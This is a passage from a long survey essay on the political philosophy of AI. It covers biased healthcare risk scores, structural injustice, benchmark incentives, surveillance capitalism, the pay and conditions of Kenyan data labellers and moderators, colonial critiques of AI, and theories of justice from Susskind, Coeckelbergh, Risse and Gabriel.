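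Much of the bias was easy to remove. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black if it predicted chronic illness. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on an index that combined health and cost, which cut this excess by 84%.

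### Why equally ill patients cost less

Better software would send more sick Black patients to the programme, which an engineer could reasonably call a success for technical repair, but it would leave unexplained why hospitals had been spending less on them. Himmelreich and Lim use the case to show what a structural explanation adds. Some of their hypotheses concern doctors. A doctor who does not think Black people inferior may still respond less to their needs, because common stereotypes can affect how seriously doctors take a complaint of pain. Other hypotheses concern distance, because white patients live closer to medical care in many parts of the United States. Black Americans also trust the medical system less, and people who distrust doctors see them less often.

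Many writers trace this distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Himmelreich and Lim reply that too few Black Americans know of the study for it to be the direct cause. They attribute the distrust instead to the expectations and stories about medicine that circulate today. They argue that a structural account should separate what started a disadvantage from what sustains it, because reformers can change only the latter. They add that small disadvantages accumulate. Missing one hospital programme may do a patient little harm, but the same patient may also live far from a clinic and have a doctor who takes her less seriously.

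A university that admits only applicants with high test scores applies one rule to everybody, yet it shuts out people whose schools prepared them badly. Himmelreich and Lim also think that justice can sometimes justify preferential hiring or admission, even though this is arguably unfair in the narrow sense of treating like cases alike. Someone who loses a place under such a policy will want to know why she should bear the burden of a school system she did not design. A theory of justice has to answer that question, which requires more than pointing to the social structure.

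Sceptics have a more basic objection, which Himmelreich and Lim acknowledge. A structural explanation that identifies no agent or causal mechanism may be little more than a guess with political appeal. They reply that social scientists use structural explanations all the time. That is true, but it does not help a hospital decide what to do. Stereotypes, distance and distrust call for different remedies, and a list of hypotheses does not show how much each one contributes. Data alone often cannot show this either, because different causal models can fit the same dataset, as Kusner and Loftus explain in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Records of visa decisions, for example, might look the same whether or not officials took applicants' religion into account.

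Kusner and Loftus recommend experiments and expert knowledge, and the health-care research includes some of both. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only what the software predicted, and the bias fell. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, where those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care. Every patient in their own study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap in spending. A structural explanation can therefore be quite precise, but only after researchers have tested its parts one at a time, and until then it is mostly useful for deciding what to investigate.

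### Deferring to a score

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that applying the same rule to everybody does not make an algorithm's procedure just in a society with structural injustice. This challenges some defenders of algorithms, who concede that the results can be unjust but maintain that the procedure is just. A just procedure must treat like cases alike, and in such a society it is hard to tell from the data which cases are alike. Suppose two men each have three arrests for carrying marijuana, but police search people every day where the first man lives and hardly ever where the second lives. The second man has probably carried marijuana far more often, but a score that counts arrests will treat the two as equals.

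Himmelreich and Lim give a similar example from hiring. An employer chooses Emily over Lakisha because Emily seems better qualified. To judge whether this was fair, he would have to know which differences between the candidates would still exist in a just society, and he can't learn that from their applications.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say an official is guilty of "doxastic negligence" if they carelessly adopt a belief about somebody because an algorithm produced it. They want officials to withhold belief, gather more information and judge for themselves whether two cases are really similar. They think this takes powers of deliberation that only humans have. That was a natural view of tools that turn a fixed list of inputs into a number, but it is harder to defend now that AI systems can ask for missing information and discuss an unusual case.

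Human review can also do little to correct a biased score. The doctors in Obermeyer's study saw information from their patients' records and took part in deciding who entered the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Changing what the software predicted did far more to reduce the bias. Officials still seem to have a duty to ask what the data leave out before acting on a score, but they may often fulfil it best by demanding a better score.

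An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, argues that treating people as free requires engaging with the claims they make for themselves, and that a system that governs by prediction may fail to do this even with perfect data. Unlike Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's argument, this one would also apply in a just society. It is convincing where a forecast replaces a hearing, but weaker where a judge consults a forecast, listens to the defendant and then gives reasons that the defendant can dispute.

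### One arbitrary rule used everywhere

Sometimes an algorithm rejects people for no good reason, because it has picked up an accidental pattern in its training data. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary decision of this kind does not usually wrong anybody. Human decision-makers have always used odd criteria too. But one automated system can replace thousands of them, as Creel and Hellman note in the 2021 conference abstract of the same work. If the same accidental pattern then counts against a person wherever she applies, it can shut her out of a wide range of opportunities.

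Suppose that each of ten employers arbitrarily rejects a fifth of good applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same software, and it rejects a fifth of good applicants, all ten will reject the same fifth. The average good applicant suffers two arbitrary rejections in both cases, but the shared software concentrates them on people who then have nowhere left to apply. The same could happen to renters if every landlord in a city used the same scoring program.

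This problem can arise even when employers buy from different companies. *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar 2022), the introduction to a journal issue, summarises the argument that developers have an economic incentive to reuse a few existing datasets, so their models tend to exploit the same accidental patterns. Creel and Hellman therefore think making decisions less uniform is more promising than making them less arbitrary.

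Uniformity is not unjust when the rule is good, as when every airline rejects pilots who cannot see. It can also make mistakes easier to find and correct. In the health-care case, many hospitals relied on the same approach, so a single study could find the flaw and one manufacturer could begin to repair it for all its customers. Finding and correcting the prejudices of thousands of doctors would be much harder. A mistake in a shared rule does more harm while it stays hidden but is easier to fix once it is known, so the case for variety is strongest where outsiders cannot examine the rule.

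### If nobody is to blame, who must act?

Himmelreich and Lim separate blame from the duty to put things right. If you spill water on a friend's laptop by pure accident, she has no reason to blame you, but you should still pay for the repair. Similarly, in their view, software companies, hospitals and governments can all have duties to change the low spending on Black patients, even if nobody is to blame for it. They reject the idea that this task belongs to the state alone, because technology companies and billionaires now do so much to shape AI.

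This follows Young's idea of a shared, forward-looking duty. But so many people share the duty that each can wait for the others to act. A hospital can blame its software supplier, and the supplier can reply that the whole industry predicts cost.

The political theorist Maeve McKeown narrowed the question by asking whether anyone had the power to prevent the injustice. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe the three kinds of structural injustice that she distinguishes:

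- In pure structural injustice, people act in morally acceptable ways, and the harm comes from the combined effect of what they do.
- In avoidable structural injustice, powerful agents could change the unjust structure but fail to do so. Rich states, for example, could end homelessness.
- In deliberate structural injustice, powerful agents keep the structure in place for their own gain. McKeown's example is multinational companies that threaten to move production elsewhere in order to keep garment workers' wages low.

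McKeown holds powerful agents morally responsible in avoidable and deliberate cases, which answers the objection that Young let governments off too lightly in cases such as Sandy's. On this account, the health-care algorithm's bias looks avoidable rather than pure even before 2019, although nobody seems to have wanted it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. A company that sold cost predictions as a guide to medical need could have found this out. Any company that kept using cost in the same way after the study would have had much less of an excuse.

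McKeown's categories require evidence about what an agent knew, what it could have changed and how burdensome the change would have been. They also bring back some of the ordinary blame that Young set aside.

### AI benchmarks as an avoidable injustice

Branford and Kraft apply McKeown's categories to benchmarks, the tests AI researchers use to measure their own progress. A benchmark consists of one or more sets of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. High scores bring a research group citations, prestige and trust, so researchers work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, for example, and a team that improves a model in a less widely used language gets little recognition for it. Companies then have less reason to pay for data in that language, and its speakers get worse products, even though each researcher may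 be acting sensibly and in good faith.

This resembles a pure structural injustice, but Branford and Kraft call it avoidable because well-funded institutions create most of the leading benchmarks, technology companies profit from the rankings, and both could now foresee the harm. Instead of relying on general scores, Branford and Kraft want regulators to require repeated local evaluations in which the people affected can deliberate and contest the results.

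Their account of the incentives is persuasive, but they say less about whether any one company could change them. A company that stopped reporting scores might lose customers to rivals that kept reporting them. If so, the change would have to come from the large companies acting together or from a regulator. The European Union already has some of that power, since its AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and someone has to decide how to test whether they do.

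Two of their examples also fit the structural description poorly, because we can say who did what and hold them to account in the ordinary way. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and the partnership stayed secret until the company announced its o3 model in December 2024. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the team behind Llama 4 had "fudged" their results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

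Branford and Kraft go too far when they claim that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders away. A benchmark can make a company look good and still measure a real improvement, and the work AI systems now do outside tests leaves little doubt that they have improved. A stronger complaint is that speakers of neglected languages had no say in what would count as progress.

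## 2019 to 2025: critics turn to corporate power, labour and materials

From about 2019, a group of critics asked who controlled the companies developing AI, who did their low-paid work and where their raw materials came from. Most of these critics were computer scientists, journalists, lawyers and social scientists rather than philosophers, and they drew on political economy and the history of colonialism. They often wrote to persuade, so it helps to set out their arguments step by step before judging them.

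### Whom the research serves

In the Nature essay *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, Kalluri (2020) urged her fellow AI researchers to ask how a system shifts power. She argued that almost any system can pass as "fair" or "for good". In her account, most researchers work on giving decision-makers accurate information, and very few help the people affected by those decisions to investigate, contest or even dismantle a system. The leading systems are also so expensive to train that they favour organisations that are already powerful. If she is right, researchers who ignore power will end up serving those who already hold it.

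Even if an engineer equalised the error rates of the landlords' scoring program, landlords would still know far more about applicants than applicants know about them, and Kalluri's question draws attention to that imbalance. She praised an advocacy group, Our Data Bodies, for proposing ways to protect people's data when they deal with fair-housing and child-protection services. But giving decision makers better information sometimes helps the people they decide about. Sick Black patients gained when the makers of the health-care algorithm gave hospitals a more accurate measure of need. A tax office that uses AI to catch rich evaders also gains power, and many people would welcome that. Kalluri's question can reveal a shift of power, but we still need a standard for judging whether the shift is justified.

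Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist born in Ethiopia, wanted to change who takes part in such judgements. Her 2021 paper on algorithmic injustice set out a relational ethics that begins with the claim that designers have no neutral option. According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, she holds that a team makes a value judgement whether it ignores bias, tries to remove it or models the patterns in its data. She also argues that people harmed by a system know things about it that its designers do not, so designers should not make these choices alone and should start from the experience of those it harms most. *Understanding AI and power* groups her with Sabelo Mhlambi, who draws on the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, in which a person becomes a person through relations with others.

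That is good advice about where to begin, but it does not settle whose experience should count more when the people affected disagree, as they may well about COMPAS.

The critics soon had to ask who paid for their own research. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside linguists about the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy used in training, prejudice in collections of text too large for anyone to check, and fluent output that readers mistake for understanding. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for staying, and in early December Google told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on making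 models more efficient and less biased. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

Dean may have been right about the missing research, but authors can usually correct an omission by revising, and the paper passed a conference's own review and appeared in March 2021. The larger problem was that a company with a commercial interest in language models could decide whether its staff published criticism of them. Corporate employment does not silence every critic, and two of the three researchers who wrote an influential 2020 paper on colonial patterns in AI worked at Google's sister company DeepMind. Still, even a researcher whose employer has approved all her past papers needs its approval for the next one. Gebru founded an independent institute in December 2021 with money from charitable foundations,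 so she now depends on donors, though they do not sell the products she studies.

### Data about other people

Google could afford such research because it earned so much from advertising. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, examines that business. In her account, companies such as Google and Facebook collect more information about people's behaviour than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers and other businesses. Competition then pushes them to shape behaviour as well, because influencing what people do makes the predictions more reliable. One of her examples is the phone game Pokémon Go, whose makers charged businesses for drawing players to their premises. Zuboff concluded that these companies hold a new kind of power over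 people who do not see it and have not agreed to it.

The step from prediction to control is the weakest in Zuboff's argument. If an advertisement raises the number of buyers from one in a thousand viewers to two, it doubles sales, but 998 viewers still don't buy. The writer Cory Doctorow replied to Zuboff in 2020 that the companies' power comes much more from monopoly than from any ability to control minds. Small effects can still matter in total, as in Lazar's example of the evenly divided electorate, so Zuboff may be right to worry about the companies' power to influence people even if she overestimated its effect on any one person.

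Honest consent forms may not be enough to solve the problem, because secrecy is only part of it. Between 2018 and 2020, members of the US Congress proposed nine general privacy laws, and legislators in 28 states introduced 42 bills, according to the legal review site Jotwell. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that laws based on individual rights over data are inadequate. She imagines Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past. He posts photographs of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the site and trains a recognition program on the pictures. The police then use the program to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam shared his pictures freely and approves of how the company used them, but nobody asked Ben, who bears the consequences.

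Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies collect data mainly to learn what people with some shared feature have in common, so that they can act on everyone who has that feature.
2. Data about one person therefore affects many others, including people who never supplied any.
3. Consent gives a say only to the person who supplies the data.
4. So consent, however free and well informed, cannot represent everybody with a stake in the data.

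Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Privacy law deals almost entirely with vertical relations, although much of the profit and harm comes from horizontal ones. For instance, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from 270,000 people who downloaded an app, and through them obtained the profiles of about 87 million people.

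The argument is valid, and its first premise is plausible for advertising, credit scoring and policing. It shows that consent is insufficient, but consent can still be useful. In another version of the story, the police photograph Adam's tattoos while he is in custody, and a right to refuse would probably protect both men. Viljoen's remedy is more open to doubt. She wants democratic institutions to decide which data to collect and for what purpose, but most voters do not have Ben's tattoo and might approve the program. Her partial answer is to judge data practices by whether they create or worsen social inequality, a test that a popular program could fail, but Ben would still need rights that a majority could not remove.

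### From the mine to the user

Kate Crawford, an Australian scholar of technology, widened the inquiry to the physical world in *Atlas of AI* (2021), which includes a visit to a lithium mine in Nevada. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power* (Hao 2021), she said she hoped to move the discussion from ethical principles to power. She also said that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, because it comes from the Earth's crust, human labour and everything that people say and photograph. Her denial that AI is intelligent is much harder to defend now, but her argument does not depend on it. She holds that the price of an AI service leaves out much of its cost, that the people who bear this cost are mostly not those who gain, and that anyone who examines only the software will miss both facts.

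ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in November 2022, has a supply chain of this kind. Servers contain capacitors made with tantalum, a metal that comes largely from the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. In 2024 the M23 rebel group captured the mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo and began taxing the ore. Smelters mix ore from many mines, so a buyer can rarely tell which mine supplied a given server. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors, and factories in Taiwan make them. Microsoft installed thousands of these processors in data centres near Des Moines, Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4, a model it later offered through ChatGPT. According to the local water utility, the data centres took about 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, or 6% of the district's water use that month.

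The early models often produced violent, sexist or racist text because OpenAI had trained them on vast amounts of writing from the internet. To filter this out, the company needed people to read and label thousands of examples. It sent passages to an office in Nairobi for labelling, used the labels to train a program that detects such text, and built the program into ChatGPT. Users received polite answers that gave them no reason to think of Nairobi, Iowa or Congo.

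Tracing a chain like this shows who is involved but not how much of the damage AI causes. Tantalum is also used in phones and cars, and most of the world's lithium goes into vehicle batteries. The labelling office is easier to assess because we have the contracts and payslips.

### The Nairobi contract

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers at Sama, a San Francisco company that sold itself as an "ethical AI" business and employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, which dealt with material on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama disputed much of what the workers said.

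| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

A worker who read 250 passages a shift had just over two minutes for each, and some passages were more than a thousand words long. All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Perrigo compared their hourly take-home pay with Nairobi's minimum wage for a receptionist, then $1.52. This makes their pay look slightly worse than it was, because he used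 their pay after tax.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this rate also covered its premises, benefits, supervisors and quality checks. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

The work ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI under a separate agreement, and a billing document listed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Four employees said their managers instead attributed the cancellation to a newly published magazine investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Most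 of the labellers moved to other work that did not pay the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling the managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

### Facebook's moderators go to court

The main lawsuits concern Sama's work for Facebook and target Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractors, not OpenAI. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated posts for Facebook in Nairobi, sued in May 2022. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, he alleges that misleading job advertisements gave no warning of what the work involved, and that this amounted to forced labour and human trafficking. Sama called the allegations inaccurate. In March 2023 a group of dismissed moderators brought a second case. They say that Sama fired them for organising, and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

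Meta replied that it had never employed these people and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a company based elsewhere. It lost on jurisdiction in 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024, when AP reported that about 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion. Kenya's labour court postponed its rulings in both cases in February 2026 (Capital News, 2026). In April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators (allAfrica, 2026), but the dispute continues. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a renewed call for compensation in November by the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation. Another thirty former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

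A third case concerns posts that allegedly incited violence during Ethiopia's civil war. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook's review centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. This reasoning helps people who want to hold Meta to account, but it also gives companies an incentive to keep contractors out of countries with independent courts. The court was due to hear arguments about new evidence on 12 November 2026.

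### When low pay beats the alternatives

Sama's best defence is that its workers' alternatives were worse. BigDATAwire reported that the company said it paid nearly twice as much as other moderation firms in East Africa. Its late founder, Leila Janah, had argued that much higher pay would "distort local labor markets". CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* puts youth unemployment in Kenya as high as 67%. The labellers who objected to losing the OpenAI work plainly preferred it to having no work.

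Yet a deal can be exploitative even if both sides gain. A boatman who demands a drowning man's house in return for a rescue leaves the man better off but still takes unfair advantage of him. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the terms of such a deal with those a competitive market would produce. By that standard, Sama's wages look acceptable, since they matched or exceeded the local rate. Another philosopher, Nicholas Vrousalis, defines exploitation as profiting from power over a vulnerable person. On his view, paying the market rate does not excuse an employer if that rate is low because so many people are desperate for work.

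We can find fault with Sama's contracts without choosing between these theories. Wertheimer's comparison works only if both sides know what they are trading. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan told CBS that she thought Sama had hired her as a translator, but she ended up reviewing images of dismembered bodies. If workers did not know what the job would do to them, their acceptance of the wage is little evidence that the wage was fair.

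Better terms for the labellers would also have cost OpenAI very little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. An extra $1.50 an hour would have roughly doubled most workers' pay and cost $24,000, ignoring tax. In January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. Higher pay for three dozen people would hardly have distorted the labour market of a city of several million. Being able to pay more does not by itself create a duty to do so, but it makes the low wage much harder to defend as necessary. It also suggests improving such jobs before abolishing them, since the labellers lost their income because of the cancellation.

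### Colonial history and colonial metaphor

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two researchers at DeepMind and one at Oxford, see an older pattern in work of this kind. They use the word "coloniality" for the relations of power that survive after colonial rule ends, and they find it in five places: automated decisions, low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems on vulnerable people, international rules for AI, and development projects. As an example of testing on vulnerable people, they write that Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there, before using them in the United States and Britain. The Kenyan case fits this account less well than the Nigerian one, because the company had already worked on the American election of 2016.

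"Colonial" can be an analogy or an explanation. As an analogy, it compares companies that take data and cheap labour with empires that took land and cheap labour. The comparison can suggest useful questions, such as why Cambridge Analytica became an international scandal only after Western elections were at stake, but it does not explain low pay in Nairobi. As an explanation, it is the claim that colonial rule left behind poverty and poorly enforced labour laws, and that companies now go where labour is cheap and the rules are lax. Mohamed and colleagues cite research that links colonial rule to present-day inequality.

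The historical claim is probably partly true, and colonial history also helps to explain why so many educated Kenyans speak English, but it cannot be the whole explanation for low pay. Workers for the labelling platform Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that, once they counted unpaid training and meetings, they earned less than $5 an hour in the United States and around $4 in Portugal, which was itself a colonial power for five centuries. Workers who compete for piecework with no one to bargain for them can evidently end up with low pay anywhere. Himmelreich and Lim's distinction applies here, because colonial history may explain how a disadvantage began while present contracts and laws sustain it. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest", and note that labelling work also brings income and flexibility.

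Karen Hao, the journalist who had interviewed Crawford, made the comparison the theme of her bestseller *Empire of AI* (2025). She argued that OpenAI and its rivals behave like empires because they claim resources that are not theirs, profit from cheap labour and justify both by promising progress for everyone. The book combines a history of OpenAI with reporting from Kenya, Chile and elsewhere, and much of its account of labour matches Perrigo's.

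Its figures on water drew more criticism. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the district's residents. In late 2025 the writer Andy Masley showed that this figure was about a thousand times too high because of a mix-up between litres and cubic metres. With the right units, the planned maximum was roughly as much as the residents used, and Masley expected actual use to be far lower. Hao acknowledged the mistake. Masley also objected to her use of a forecast that AI would need up to 1.7 trillion gallons of water worldwide in 2027. That figure counts all the water withdrawn, including water used to generate electricity, and about nine-tenths of it would return to its source.

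These corrections seriously weaken the book's case that AI threatens water supplies, but not its reporting on labour. The residents of Cerrillos had a legitimate complaint even without the inflated number. A Chilean environmental court partly reversed Google's permit in early 2024 because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google then said it would start again with a design that used far less water.

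### What shifting power would take

Data workers in Kenya have less bargaining power than the residents of Cerrillos, who had a court that could stop construction. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked on products of Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, told CBS that when workers push for protection, companies often close and move to a neighbouring country. By 2025 moderators for Meta in Ghana were making similar complaints about their conditions.

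Giving the Kenyan government more power would not necessarily help these workers. President William Ruto has offered technology companies financial incentives to come, and Gathimba argues that the government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side. The jobs are precarious in any case. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama announced the layoffs in April 2026 after losing a contract with Meta. Some of Sama's workers had complained about seeing sex videos recorded with Meta's smart glasses. According to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*, Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, Sama said that nobody had told it of any failure, and a workers' organisation said that Meta was punishing people for speaking out. The videos also illustrate Viljoen's point about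 consent, since someone the glasses record may never have agreed to Meta's terms.

Making the company that buys the work legally responsible looks more promising. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) explain in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that the dismissed moderators hold Meta responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. If that principle prevailed, a company could no longer escape its duties by hiring workers through a contractor. Some companies would probably then buy less labour from Kenya, and the people who lost their jobs would have reason to object. A law in the buyer's home country would reduce this risk because it would apply wherever the contractor operated. The European Union adopted such a law in 2024, requiring large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and act on them. It has since limited the law to the very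 largest companies and dropped the common rules under which victims could have claimed damages.

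## 2018 to 2023: the first books, the first journal issue and a theory of justice for AI

Between 2018 and 2023, several writers looked to political philosophy for a standard to judge the shifts of power Kalluri had asked about. A subfield formed around their books and essays.

### Susskind: rules that nobody can break

Jamie Susskind, a British barrister, argued in *Future Politics* (2018) that those who control the most powerful digital technologies will increasingly control everyone else, so people must decide how far such systems should direct their lives, and on what terms. He divided this power into force, scrutiny and "perception-control", meaning control over what people see and believe about the world.

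Susskind argued that software can force people to obey the law. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but a self-driving car that never exceeds the limit takes that choice away, even from someone who is rushing a sick child to hospital. Law has always left some room for disobedience, from harmless shortcuts to deliberate protest against unjust rules. Software can remove that room, and companies will often write it. Susskind therefore wanted companies to disclose how their systems work. He also proposed a new separation of powers, in which no company could have a monopoly over force, scrutiny or perception-control, or significant control over more than one of them.

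The comparison with a constitution is weak in one respect, because courts can overrule ministers and legislatures can refuse them money, but a search company has no authority over a car maker. Keeping the two companies separate would limit how much power each could gather, but it would not give the public any say over how each used that power. In his next book, *The Digital Republic* (2022), Susskind drew on the republican tradition that Pettit had revived and paid more attention to holding such power to account.

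### A journal issue and its reasons

In August 2022 the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published its special issue on the political philosophy of data and AI. In their introduction, Zimmermann and colleagues said that political philosophers had written relatively little about AI, although other disciplines had a thriving literature on its politics and philosophers had a fast-growing one on its ethics. Some old problems had returned on a larger scale, such as the question of when an official may judge a person by statistics about similar people. Other problems seemed new. Philosophers had developed theories of privacy with eavesdroppers in mind, and these do not fit cases where strangers can infer a person's secrets from her online traces. Theories of legitimacy that cover only state power also leave out the power of unelected corporations.

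Four of the eight papers concern fair decisions, including those on deference to scores and on arbitrary rules. In another of the four, Jorgensen argues that a court can violate a defendant's right to an individualised judgment when it predicts her conduct from what similar people did. She would allow a predictor only if it is transparent, the person can control it, and its benefits to the people it burdens outweigh the burdens. A court could then perhaps count missed hearings but not age. But age is one of the better predictors of reoffending, so a court that ignored it would make more mistakes about whom to release.

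The other four papers concern power. Vredenburgh argues that opaque software at work makes employees less free, because they cannot understand the reasons for the rules they work under. She blames managers' control over information more than the complexity of the software. Christiano argues that people depend on their social networks for political information, and that some networks are much less reliable than others. Targeted messages can exploit this difference, so some citizens are easier to manipulate and lose political influence. Voorhoeve and Wolmarans want to replace consent as the test for sharing data. They ask whether users had valuable enough opportunities to choose and to avoid harm, given their different abilities, and they also count the effects on third parties. Counting those effects would at least cover people like Viljoen's Ben, whom consent leaves out. Benn and Lazar examine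 the use of AI to influence behaviour.

### Coeckelbergh: what an algorithm lets citizens know

*The Political Philosophy of AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) is an introduction for a wider audience. Coeckelbergh argues that AI is "political through and through", and that we should think of it as artificial power as well as artificial intelligence. He distinguishes several forms of that power. As Uzuegbunam (2024) summarizes them in *Mark Coeckelbergh, The Political Philosophy of AI*, a platform exercises one form when it steers a user with tailored content, another when it controls data that others need, and another when it shapes how people see themselves.

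Babushkina (2023), in *Power, Knowledge, and AI in Political Decision-Making*, reconstructs his argument that AI can weaken the citizens of a democracy in two ways. Citizens should form their opinions, including about the government, by weighing reasons. Recommendation algorithms determine which reasons a person sees, and tend to show her more of what she already believes. She thinks she is consulting many sources, so she does not notice that her choices have narrowed. Officials also make decisions about citizens, and an official who relies on an opaque system cannot explain its output to the people affected.

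The first half of this argument now looks weaker than the second. In 2023, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported an experiment, run with Meta, that cut the like-minded content in more than 23,000 Facebook users' feeds by about a third for three months. They found no measurable effect on how polarised the users' attitudes were. Three months is a short time, but the result makes it harder to assume that people become more polarised because their feeds show them mostly like-minded content.

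Coeckelbergh asks whether the knowledge AI offers is good enough for political decisions, but Babushkina objects that he does not show that AI offers knowledge at all. If knowledge is justified true belief, she argues, an AI system produces only an information product, which may be false, senseless or misread. This is a useful warning about risk scores but too sweeping as a general claim, because an official who checks a system's answer against the records can come to know something by using it. Uzuegbunam wanted more perspectives from marginalised groups and more practical recommendations. Much of the early literature also offers too few practical recommendations.

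### Risse: who owns the patterns

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues in *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023) that political theorists can no longer treat technology as a side issue, because it shapes what people can know and own, and may eventually shape who counts as a member of society. He uses the Amish as an example of people who decide together which technologies to allow.

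Risse's argument about data begins with the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who argued in 1609 that nobody could own the sea, because nobody can occupy it and one ship's passage leaves as much sea for the next. Risse sees a parallel in the patterns that companies find in large collections of data. One shopper's purchases reveal little, and the valuable patterns appear only in the records of very many people. Since those people generate them together, he argues, control over the patterns should by default be collective, and private claims to them need a special justification.

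Grotius, however, argued that no one, including states, should control the sea. If anybody could use the patterns in medical records as freely as ships use the sea, patients would have good reason to object. The comparison gives some support to denying companies ownership, but Risse needs a separate argument for putting a public body in charge. A simpler argument is probably better: people should have a say over what they produce together and others then use to make decisions about them.

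### Gabriel: AI inside the basic structure

These books map many problems but do not derive a single set of standards for AI. Gabriel attempted that in his 2022 essay. His argument has five steps:

1. Principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions taken together.
2. Those institutions are sociotechnical systems, in which people, rules and technology work together as one practice.
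3. AI now shapes how some of them distribute benefits and burdens, as in bail, welfare and lending.
4. In these places AI affects "background justice" and has a profound effect on people's life chances, which were Rawls's two grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice.
5. So principles of justice apply to the design and use of AI there.

Background justice is the idea that fair individual deals can add up to an unfair society. If nobody corrects the results of many market transactions, some people may become so poor that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Taxes, schools and welfare offices are supposed to prevent this. Software that decides who gets credit or benefits now does part of their work and can make the unfairness worse. Gabriel borrows an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale to show how a label can help make itself true. An engineer can study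 a bridge without changing it, but a lender who labels a borrower risky and charges her more makes her more likely to default. On a €10,000 loan, raising the interest rate from 5% to 15% raises the yearly cost from €500 to €1,500.

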